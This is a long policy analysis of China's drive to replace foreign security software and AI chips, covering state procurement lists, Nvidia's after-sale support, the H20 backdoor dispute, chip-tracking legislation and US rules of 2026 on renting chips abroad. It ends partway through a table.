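There seem to be no public figures on how many companies replaced their foreign products by the June deadline. The best clue is that five weeks later, on 6 August 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a formal review of the products Palo Alto sells in the country. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) gives the purpose as protecting critical information infrastructure and national security. The review suggests that Palo Alto still had Chinese customers, perhaps important ones. The regulator may also have wanted a firmer legal basis for a ban it had so far imposed by private notice.

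The day after China announced its review of Palo Alto Networks, Gartner's *China's Review of Palo Alto Networks Signals Need for Cybersecurity Technology Review* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026) advised security managers to list the foreign technology they used. The January order had already required such an inventory, so the advice suggests, though only weakly, that some organisations had not complied. Some of Gartner's clients may be foreign companies that never received the order. The Next Web's *China opens a cybersecurity review into Palo Alto Networks* notes that such a review can restrict sales to critical sectors while it is under way. The regulator had apparently announced no outcome by early December.

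China's rules for these reviews treat both withholding and tampering as risks. An earlier version from the Cyberspace Administration of China required operators of critical infrastructure, when submitting a purchase for review, to have the supplier promise not to illegally take users' data, illegally control their equipment, or interrupt supply or necessary technical support without good reason. A US company may be able to keep the first two promises, but its ability to keep the third depends partly on the US government. In 2025, Synopsys closed its support portal to Chinese customers because of a US government order. The provision does not specify whether such an order would count as a good reason.

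## China's approved list and the removal of foreign chips from state-funded data centres

The order against foreign security software follows a pattern that Chinese officials had already set for office computers, servers and databases. Under Xinchuang, government bodies and state companies replace foreign products with Chinese ones that state evaluators have approved. In late 2025 and 2026 the government extended this approach to AI accelerators by approving a first group of Chinese AI chips and reportedly telling state-funded data centres to stop installing foreign ones. These measures mostly affect new purchases rather than machines already in use, so US suppliers' position in China will shrink more slowly than the purchasing figures suggest.

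### From government offices to state companies

The name of the Xinchuang programme is short for a Chinese phrase meaning "information technology application innovation", and an industry committee took that name in 2016. The programme reflects fears that American products might spy on their users, as Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance suggested, and that American companies might have to stop supplying Chinese customers, as the US action against Huawei showed in 2019. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported an order for government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years, with 30% to go in 2020, 50% in 2021 and the remaining 20% in 2022.

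The best-known instruction to state companies is Document 79, which the Chinese government reportedly issued in September 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2024 that it requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. Its exact terms are hard to check because the government has not published it and, according to the newspaper's sources, officials let executives see it but not copy it. The reported order concerns software, so it is not evidence that state companies had to give up foreign AI chips in 2022.

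### What the evaluators test

Two state bodies run the secure and reliable evaluation, which covers processors, AI chips, operating systems, databases and the chips that control printers. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center leads it, and its partner is the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. In its *测评公告（2024年第33号）* (2024), the lead centre describes itself as a national authority that also analyses security flaws and assesses risks.

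The evaluators look at the developer as well as the product. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) reports that the criteria include core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, and that they cover design, manufacture, supply, support and maintenance. A chip that works well today could therefore fail if its maker seems unlikely to keep supplying fixes. US companies would struggle with that test because the US government can order them to stop, as it did with suppliers of chip-design software in 2025.

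Products that pass receive one of three levels, and Level III is the highest. Tao Ran of the Chinese trade site IT168, in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026), lists what evaluators examine for Level III:

- whether the key steps of design, development and production take place in China
- whether the maker has the intellectual property rights it needs
- whether supply can continue
- whether the maker discloses known risks
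- how it maintains the product after sale.

A certificate lasts three years from the announcement. Tao sees this as a move from a one-off test to continuing supervision, since a maker must keep investing to hold its level. But an operator that buys a chip late in those three years will probably still be running it after the certificate expires, and will still need updates from the maker.

Approved products can still depend on American technology. Zhaoxin and Hygon make processors that use x86, the instruction set that Intel created and most PC software requires. Zhaoxin announced in September 2026 that its KH-50000 server processor had reached Level II (PR Newswire, *兆芯开胜KH-50000服务器CPU成功通过国家安全可靠Ⅱ级测评*, 2026). Tao argues that the certificate does not settle how risky it is to depend on x86 licences, and doubts whether Hygon's design would pass the closer scrutiny of Level III.

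*9项电子行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* summarises a separate set of Chinese industry standards from 2024 that also uses the label "secure and reliable". The standard for server operating systems covers those based on the Linux kernel, an international open-source project, and includes requirements for support and service. Chinese standard-setters thus accept foreign upstream code, provided that a supplier delivers and supports the finished system.

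### Who has to buy from the list

The duty to buy approved products is clearest for ordinary computers. Under procurement standards that China's finance and industry ministries published in December 2023, party and government bodies from township level upwards must require approved processors and operating systems when they buy desktops, laptops or servers.

Buyers of AI chips seem to follow the list more because they are expected to than because a published rule requires it. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* calls it a de facto catalogue for government agencies, centrally owned state companies and other organisations that Xinchuang covers. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* describes it as an increasingly important reference for the same kinds of buyer and for operators of critical infrastructure.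 A purchasing manager at a state bank may treat the list as compulsory because choosing an unlisted chip would require an explanation, a reason that doesn't apply to a private internet company.

### The first approved AI chips

On 26 May 2026 the two evaluation bodies published results that for the first time included chips for AI training and inference (running a trained model). The announcement is titled 安全可靠测评结果公告（2026年第2号）, or "Announcement of Safety and Reliability Evaluation Results (No. 2, 2026)". Nine chips from seven makers passed, all at Level I. A second group followed in September.

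| Maker | Passed in May 2026, all Level I | Passed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 | Ascend 950, Level II |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 | |
| Biren | Biren 166 | |
| Hygon | DCU-3G | |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X | |
| MetaX | MXC600 | |
| Moore Threads | PH100 | |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | | Kunlunxin M100, Level I |

Cambricon, a Beijing company that the Chinese press often calls China's Nvidia, was the most conspicuous absence from the May list. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, notes that Kunlunxin and Enflame, another well-known maker, were also missing. The three had not necessarily failed, because companies choose whether to submit their chips, according to an unnamed South China Morning Post source cited by Tom's Hardware. Kunlunxin's success four months later fits that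 explanation.

Cambricon had another route to state buyers, because in December 2025 the government added it and Huawei to a separate Xinchuang procurement list for AI processors. Cambricon did not need the certificate to make large sales before May, since its revenue rose 453% in 2025. It is harder to predict whether the company will now lose orders from state buyers without it.

Server makers quickly saw commercial value in the new category. ITBear's *浪潮计算机携手芯片伙伴通过安全可靠测评认证，实力锻造AI算力产业先发优势* (2026), a promotional article for the server maker Inspur Computer, presented its chip partners' certificates as a head start in the market. Certifying a chip does not certify the cluster that uses it. Tao thinks Level II lets the Ascend 950 into sensitive work such as financial risk control and government AI models, but that a security assessment of a whole cluster would take much more engineering.

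Level I may also mean slightly different things in the May and September results. Tom's Hardware says the May chips had to meet version 3.0 of the requirements, whereas Tao discusses the September results under version 4.0.

### From half Chinese chips to all Chinese chips

The approved list identifies the Chinese chips that state buyers can trust. It does not by itself remove foreign chips, which the government has tried to do through quotas and orders to data centres.

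The South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that authorities required publicly owned computing centres to obtain more than half their chips from Chinese makers. It traced the figure to a guideline that Shanghai had issued in 2024 for centres in the city. Such a quota leaves many operators with two sets of suppliers. A centre that is half Nvidia and half Huawei Ascend needs drivers and firmware from both companies, and its engineers have to maintain two sets of AI software. The US supplier's update channel then reaches fewer machines, but the centre still depends on it.

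On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* quotes the main terms. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more. Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

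The 30% threshold spares operators the most expensive replacements, because a nearly finished centre might need its racks, cooling and software plans redesigned, while a builder at an early stage can still change them. The threshold also means the order affects few foreign chips already in use. *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington research institute, overstates the order's effect when it says the order effectively cut one of the Chinese AI sector's last dependencies on US chips. The same brief says the order gave no guidelines for existing data centres. Chips that operators did remove could also go to private companies, which would then need the updates instead.

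How much of China's computing the order covers depends on what counts as state funding. Trivium China believes that the vast majority of data centres take some state money, which would exempt only a small group of private companies that build their own. Those companies may still have very large capacity. The Chinese broker Zhongyuan Securities, in a note carried by Eastmoney as *中原证券：国产芯片发布计划大幅提前 算力投入呈现加速趋势* (2026), cites estimates that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, will have about 5.3 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, and Alibaba about 3.9. It also puts the ten largest companies and institutions' share of the country's AI computing at 57.9%.

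Electricity subsidies complicate the question of what counts as state funding. Trivium China cites a Financial Times report that local governments were cutting some large data centres' power bills by up to half, after technology companies complained that Chinese chips cost more to run. If such a subsidy counted as state funding, the order would reach many private operators. Otherwise, the subsidy would encourage them to choose Chinese chips without forbidding foreign ones.

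*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report that the government was drafting a still larger plan, to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was leading the work. The network would link the country's scattered computing centres by 2028, and the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

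The 80% minimum sounds less strict than the November order, which allowed no foreign AI chips in new state-funded projects. The two may measure different things, in which case every AI chip could be Chinese while some of the memory, network equipment or software came from abroad. Or the planners may have wanted room for some foreign chips in case Chinese factories could not make enough. Constantin concludes that the plan would squeeze out Nvidia and the other big US designer, AMD, but an 80% minimum does not require that.

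According to Tom's Hardware, all the makers on the May list compete for limited production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose factories ran at more than 93% of capacity in 2025. If China forbids foreign chips faster than its own industry can replace them, data centres would have to wait or make do with less computing.

### Published rules and unnamed sources

Much of what outsiders know about these measures comes from news reports with unnamed sources. The published documents are generally milder.

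| Measure | Main content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Document 79, 2022 | State companies replace foreign software by 2027 | Unpublished, from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources |
| Procurement standards, 2023 | Government bodies require approved processors and operating systems | Published |
| 50% requirement, 2024 to 2025 | Public computing centres use mostly Chinese chips | Shanghai published its guideline, while the national requirement rests on a news report |
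| Industry ministry's action plan, 2025 | More Chinese substitutes for imports | Published |
| November 2025 order | Only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded projects | Unpublished, from Reuters's unnamed sources |
| Secure and reliable list, May and September 2026 | Approves individual AI chips | Published |
| $295 billion plan, 2026 | At least 80% Chinese core technology | Draft, from Bloomberg's unnamed sources |

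The *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) is an example of the milder public tone. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released it with the market regulator two months before the reported November order. The plan's English translators, at Georgetown University, summarise it as calling for more vigorous import substitution in semiconductors and other fields. But it also promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment in government procurement, which is in tension with a ban on foreign chips.

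On 22 May 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning agency, said the agency was guiding Chinese AI models to adapt more quickly to Chinese chips, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial security. The statement supports the news reports' account of what the government wants but doesn't confirm any quota.

Trivium China points out that because the November guidance is not a public regulation, officials can let some foreign chips in later if the policy proves premature. They can also tighten the policy without notice. Committing to foreign accelerators for the long term is therefore risky for operators even where no rule forbids it, so the guidance may influence purchases well beyond the projects it formally covers.

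### How far purchases have shifted

Xinchuang has had more effect on office computer purchases where the state controls the buyer. The consultancy Sinolytics, using data from the government procurement website and Donghai Securities, found that machines with Chinese processors made up 61% of public-sector desktop PC purchases in 2025. Their share of the whole market was about 20%, so it must have been even lower among private buyers. Most customers who could choose freely kept buying machines with Intel or AMD processors.

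Chinese makers have done better in the general market with AI accelerators. Their share of China's AI chip market rose from 35% in the first half of 2025 to 46% in the second, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Zhongyuan's note. Tom's Hardware reports that they delivered 1.65 million of 4 million units over the full year, or 41%, which is consistent with the half-year figures. Huawei shipped about 812,000 units, roughly half the Chinese total.

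Xinchuang explains only part of the shift to Chinese AI chips. US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so many private companies bought Chinese accelerators even though they preferred foreign ones. The AI figures are therefore a poor measure of how well the approved list works, especially as the list contained no AI chips until May 2026.

There seems to be no comparable count for 2026 yet. Zhongyuan expects the Chinese share to rise considerably, and Morgan Stanley has forecast 76% by 2030. Zhongyuan's note also gives China's self-sufficiency in integrated circuits as 24% for the first five months of 2026, up seven percentage points on 2025. That figure covers all integrated circuits, including the simplest components, so it is a poor guide to AI servers.

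### Why installed machines change more slowly

A share of purchases covers only the machines bought in one period, while a share of installed machines also includes older ones that operators have not yet retired. When purchases are shifting towards Chinese products, the Chinese share of installed machines therefore lags behind the Chinese share of purchases.

An imaginary group of data centres has 1,000 accelerators, 100 of them Chinese. Each year it buys 500 more and retires 100 old foreign ones. In the first year 46% of its purchases are Chinese, the same share as in the second half of 2025. In the second year it buys only Chinese chips.

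| | Chinese | Foreign | Total | Chinese share of installed machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After year 1 (buys 230 Chinese, 270 foreign) | 330 | 1,070 | 1,400 | 24% |
| After year 2 (buys 500 Chinese) | 830 | 970 | 1,800 | 46% |

After the first year, the Chinese share of installed machines is about half the Chinese share of purchases. The number of foreign accelerators has grown from 900 to 1,070, so more machines now need a US supplier's updates. After a full year without foreign purchases, foreign chips still make up more than half of the total.

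The starting numbers are invented, but something similar probably happened in 2025. If Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million of 4 million accelerators, foreign makers delivered about 2.35 million. Operators are very unlikely to have retired that many foreign accelerators in the same year, because computing power was so scarce. The number of foreign accelerators in China therefore almost certainly rose while their share of sales fell.

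The gap closes faster when machines are replaced often, or when growth is so rapid that new purchases soon outnumber old machines. Office PCs change more slowly. If a ministry replaces a fifth of its computers each year and 61% of the replacements are Chinese models, it converts only about 12% of its computers in that year.

Counting chips can also exaggerate the change in computing power. FDD says Chinese hardware still trails American chips in performance, and Trivium China describes how Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. If each foreign chip in the example did twice the work of a Chinese one, Chinese chips would provide 13% of the computing power after the first year, although they made up 24% of the machines and 46% of the purchases. The factor of two is an assumption, and the difference would be smaller between newer Ascend chips and older Nvidia models.

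The older foreign machines seem to matter most for training large models. In September 2026, almost a year after the reported order to state-funded data centres, AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cited analysts as saying that Chinese companies still often relied on US chips to train AI models, though they were increasingly adopting domestic ones.

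## Nvidia accelerators used by Chinese firms, at home and abroad

Nvidia makes most of the US chips on which Chinese companies train AI models. In November 2026 it said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. The ones already there can run for years, and their owners can still download new drivers. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, where the data centre's owner gets ordinary support from Nvidia. US suppliers have more influence over these rented chips than over most of the Nvidia chips in China. However, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will probably make Chinese companies stop using many of the rented chips.

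### What Nvidia supplies after the sale

The updates an Nvidia owner needs most are also the easiest to get. Anyone can download the driver for Nvidia's data-centre chips from a public website without an account. CUDA is also free, and Nvidia offers installers that work without an internet connection. Neither the driver nor CUDA needs activation. A Chinese operator can therefore put one copy on its own mirror, test it, and install it on thousands of servers without contacting Nvidia again.

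Other products and services usually require an account or a contract.

| What Nvidia supplies | How an operator gets it | Does it work offline afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator driver, with firmware that the chip loads at start-up | Public download | Yes |
| CUDA and its libraries | Public download, with a free account for some items | Yes |
| Network card firmware | Mostly public download, or from the server maker | Yes |
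| Firmware for whole servers and for switches | Usually a support account, or the server maker | Yes |
| Nvidia AI Enterprise, a supported package of AI software | Paid subscription | Mostly, though dividing a chip between virtual machines needs a licence server, which can be local |
| Repair and replacement parts | Warranty or support contract | No, each repair needs parts and skilled staff |

Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel, so Chinese engineers could maintain that part themselves if they had to. They could not maintain the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, because that firmware is closed source and needs Nvidia's signature.

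Nvidia's older chips give some idea of what losing updates would do. In August 2025 Nvidia released CUDA 13, which no longer supports the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. V100s still work with earlier versions of CUDA, but new AI software is increasingly built for later ones, so V100 owners must either adapt that software or do without it. Chinese owners of newer chips would face the same gradual decline if Nvidia stopped supplying them with updates.

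Washington could try to bring that about by ordering Nvidia to block Chinese downloads. But the order would work less well than the 2025 cutoff of chip-design software, whose suppliers could close their customers' accounts. Nvidia's driver is available worldwide, so a Chinese company could get a copy through a contact in Dubai.

Nvidia's driver would be a poor way to attack Chinese customers because Nvidia publishes the same file for everyone. An altered version would also reach American banks and laboratories, any of which might find the change. Operators also choose when to install the driver, whereas the CrowdStrike security update that failed in 2024 installed automatically.

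### Authorised and smuggled chips

A chip is authorised if Nvidia or its partners sold it to a Chinese customer legally, either under a licence or before US rules required one. Smuggled chips reached China without the licence they needed, often through companies in other Asian countries. Authorised and smuggled chips are identical and run the same publicly downloadable software, but they differ in access to services that depend on a contract.

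In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company serviced and supported only authorised products.

That warning has some force because accelerators fail often. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have about 90 such faults a year. Many would need only a restart, but an owner without a warranty would have to handle the rest alone.

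A repair trade has grown up because Nvidia refuses to support smuggled chips. Reuters reported, also in July 2025, that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. They charged roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, a small part of the price of a new H100. Smuggled chips are therefore more expensive to run without Nvidia's support, but still usable. By refusing support, Nvidia, and indirectly the US government, also loses most of its contact with the chips' owners.

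### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power, which kept it within US export limits when Nvidia introduced it. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called the security risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, and to hand over supporting documents.

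Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. In it, the regulator asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and gave two reasons for concern. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 can be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia could have such technology without putting it in that chip, and the notice described no test.

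Nvidia denied the claim the same evening. A spokesperson told the Southern Metropolis Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a blog post that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers could find and use them.

In the sixteen months since, nobody seems to have published technical evidence of a tracking or shutdown function in the H20. This is moderately good evidence that the chip has no such function, because Chinese laboratories have plenty of H20s to examine and the Chinese government would gain from demonstrating one publicly. A well-hidden function is still possible, and outsiders cannot fully check Nvidia's denial because much of the chip's firmware is closed.

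Geopolitechs explains that such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and puts the largest likely fine for the company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater threat was a formal security review. After the US memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products and private companies became wary of them.

Nvidia lost most of its H20 business without a formal review. News organisations reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia later said its H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million. Security was probably not the only reason, since US officials had offended many people in China by describing the H20 as a fourth-rate product that would keep China from buying more from Huawei.

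### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The American proposals that the Chinese regulator cited are mainly about location. One method uses timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds to arrive, the chip can be at most

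200 × *t* / 2 = 100 *t* kilometres away.

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow response is weak evidence of distance, because network congestion also causes delay. A chip with no outside connection cannot respond.

This method only estimates where a chip is. Nvidia would need a separate function to shut the chip down remotely. Chinese statements often mention location checks and remote shutdown together, and the US bill has given some reason for that.

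Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism", a way of checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose whether the mechanism was software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. A buyer who agreed to audits might therefore receive an unmodified chip.

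Those provisions cover checking chips, not disabling them. However, the bill as introduced also required the Commerce Department to study further measures, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. Requiring a study does not create a working kill switch, but the clause makes the Chinese suspicion easier to understand.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. His account is still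 plausible, because Nvidia had announced software in December 2025 that can estimate a chip's location.

Nvidia's software is an optional monitoring service for companies that own many accelerators. Customers install a program that sends readings such as temperature and power use to a service that Nvidia runs, and the timing of these exchanges can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia planned to offer the location function first on Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia says the program can only read information and cannot control or disable a chip.

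| | Chip Security Act, committee version | Nvidia's monitoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect chips that someone has illegally diverted | Show customers the condition and location of their own chips |
| Optional? | No, but audits could replace electronic checks | Yes |
| Could it disable a chip? | The main requirement covers checking only | No, according to Nvidia |
| Status | In mid-November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating its place in the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December | Announced in December 2025, with apparently no public figures on how many customers use it |

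Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that if audits come at predictable times, a company can move smuggled chips out before the inspectors arrive. The bill would also do little about chips already in China, because its main requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip. The owners of those chips would have no reason to install tracking software voluntarily.

### The H200 rule and the end of licensed sales

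While Congress debated tracking, the US government began to let China buy a much better chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China.

The conditions were demanding. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets them out. An exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

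- the total processing power it sent to China and Macau was less than half of what it had shipped to US customers for use at home
- the sales would not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips
- the customer had adequate security and would not give prohibited users remote access.

The laboratory test also helped the government collect money. Chips made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States for testing, and a separate order imposed a 25% tariff on such chips if they were not for the US market. President Trump had already said that the United States would receive a quarter of the value of H200 sales.

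The licence applications also required Nvidia to know its customers unusually well. They had to describe the physical security of the buyer's site and include the buyer's procedures for screening users. US officials therefore know far more about a licensed H200 cluster than about a smuggled one, and the licensed cluster's owner has more to lose if Nvidia withdraws support.

At first, according to reports cited by Mayer Brown, Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. These obstacles must have eased, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's Hopper generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips, assuming a price of $25,000 to $35,000 each.

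Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. US licensing policy had not changed. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. Kress's reported remarks concern shipments, so they are not evidence that Nvidia has stopped updating or repairing the chips it sold.

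Chinese companies were still planning around Nvidia chips at that point. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, describing Chinese AI firms as "still heavily dependent on the most frontier Nvidia chips". The reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres had been in force for a year by then, but it left private companies free to use them.

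### How many Nvidia chips remain in China

There seems to be no published count of the Nvidia chips in use in China, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. The research firm IDC put the Chinese market for AI accelerators at more than 2.7 million units in 2024, of which about 820,000 were Chinese brands and around 1.9 million were foreign. The comparable foreign figure for 2025 is about 2.35 million, which makes about 4.2 million foreign accelerators in two years, the great majority from Nvidia.

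Nvidia also sold probably more than a million accelerators in China before 2024, and tens of thousands of H200s were added in at least one quarter of 2026. But owners have retired some older chips, and the foreign total includes chips from AMD and others. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 3 to 6 million Nvidia accelerators in use in China.

Sales figures may miss smuggled chips, which adds to the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the high figure is small compared with the number of authorised chips, though smuggled chips tend to be more powerful.

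Many of the authorised chips are H20s or small cards for running finished models. An H200 does almost seven times as many calculations per second as an H20, so 80,000 H200s match more than half a million H20s. For training a large new model, a few hundred thousand of the best chips probably matter more than the millions of others.

### Rented clusters abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time on clusters in other countries. This was legal for years. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have imported.

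When a Chinese firm rents Nvidia chips, the chips' owner, not the Chinese firm, is Nvidia's customer. The owner holds the support contract, installs firmware and sends faulty chips back for repair. A firm that rents whole servers may choose the operating system and driver, but one that rents a ready-made service leaves those to the owner too. In either case, the firm relies on a company that needs Nvidia's goodwill for support and for its next order of chips.

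The US government can affect a cluster that a Chinese firm rents abroad more easily than one in China. If it ordered Nvidia to stop supporting the cluster's owner, the owner would lose repairs and the firmware provided through support accounts. The owner would probably drop a Chinese customer well before it came to that. A Chinese firm that owns its cluster at home doesn't depend on such an intermediary, and may have bought the chips expecting no support.

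Renting computing power overseas had become important to Chinese AI. Chan cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access to overseas data centres could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. The estimate came out before the new US rule, so the share may never get that high.

One of the larger suppliers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company with subsidiaries in Malaysia. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays reports that it had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders destined for Chinese companies. Megaspeed also faces accusations of helping to divert hundreds of thousands of processors into China itself. If the accusations are true, overseas data centres could be used to smuggle chips into China as well as to avoid the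 need for smuggling, and my estimate of smuggled chips above would be too low.

Nvidia reportedly limited this business before the government did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* relays a Financial Times report from early November 2026 that Nvidia had told data-centre customers to keep Chinese companies to 49% of their business. Sales staff passed on the policy, apparently without an official document. Customers will probably comply with such an informal request because they want to stay on good terms with the company that allocates scarce chips.

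### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government filed a rule that largely ended Chinese firms' freedom to rent Nvidia accelerators abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

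The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The requirement also covers data centres serving companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials will consider each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

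"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power that US export rules use. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A data centre would reach the limit with roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which score about 36,000 each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

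The government's limit is far stricter than Nvidia's. An operator with 20,000 H200s could have rented about 9,800 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's 49% policy, but the government's rule requires a licence to rent them more than about 760, or less than 4% of the total.

The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, not 90 days later as some news reports said. The 90-day delay applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. They have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

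The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. A data centre that bought chips for European customers would need a licence to rent them later to a large Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster adds that the control also covers associated software and technology. Depending on how officials classify Nvidia's drivers and firmware, some updates for a data centre that ignored the rule might therefore need a licence too. The existing exception for simple bug fixes could still cover some of these updates.

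Two provisions affect where Chinese companies can still rent computing abroad. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, so some large Chinese tenants can keep part of their computing there. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US company or has a US parent.

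The rule could still change. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. Inquisitr relays reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is resisting such limits while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is pressing for them.

### Chinese work leaving US-supported machines

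The rule should reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Alibaba said it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad.

It will also move Chinese work off machines that US companies support. Suppose China's AI developers use 100 units of computing power. In line with the forecast for 2027, 33 of those units are on Nvidia chips abroad. The other 67 are at home, about half on Nvidia chips and half on Chinese ones.

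| | Nvidia abroad | Nvidia in China | Chinese chips | Total | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 33 | 34 | 33 | 100 | 67% |
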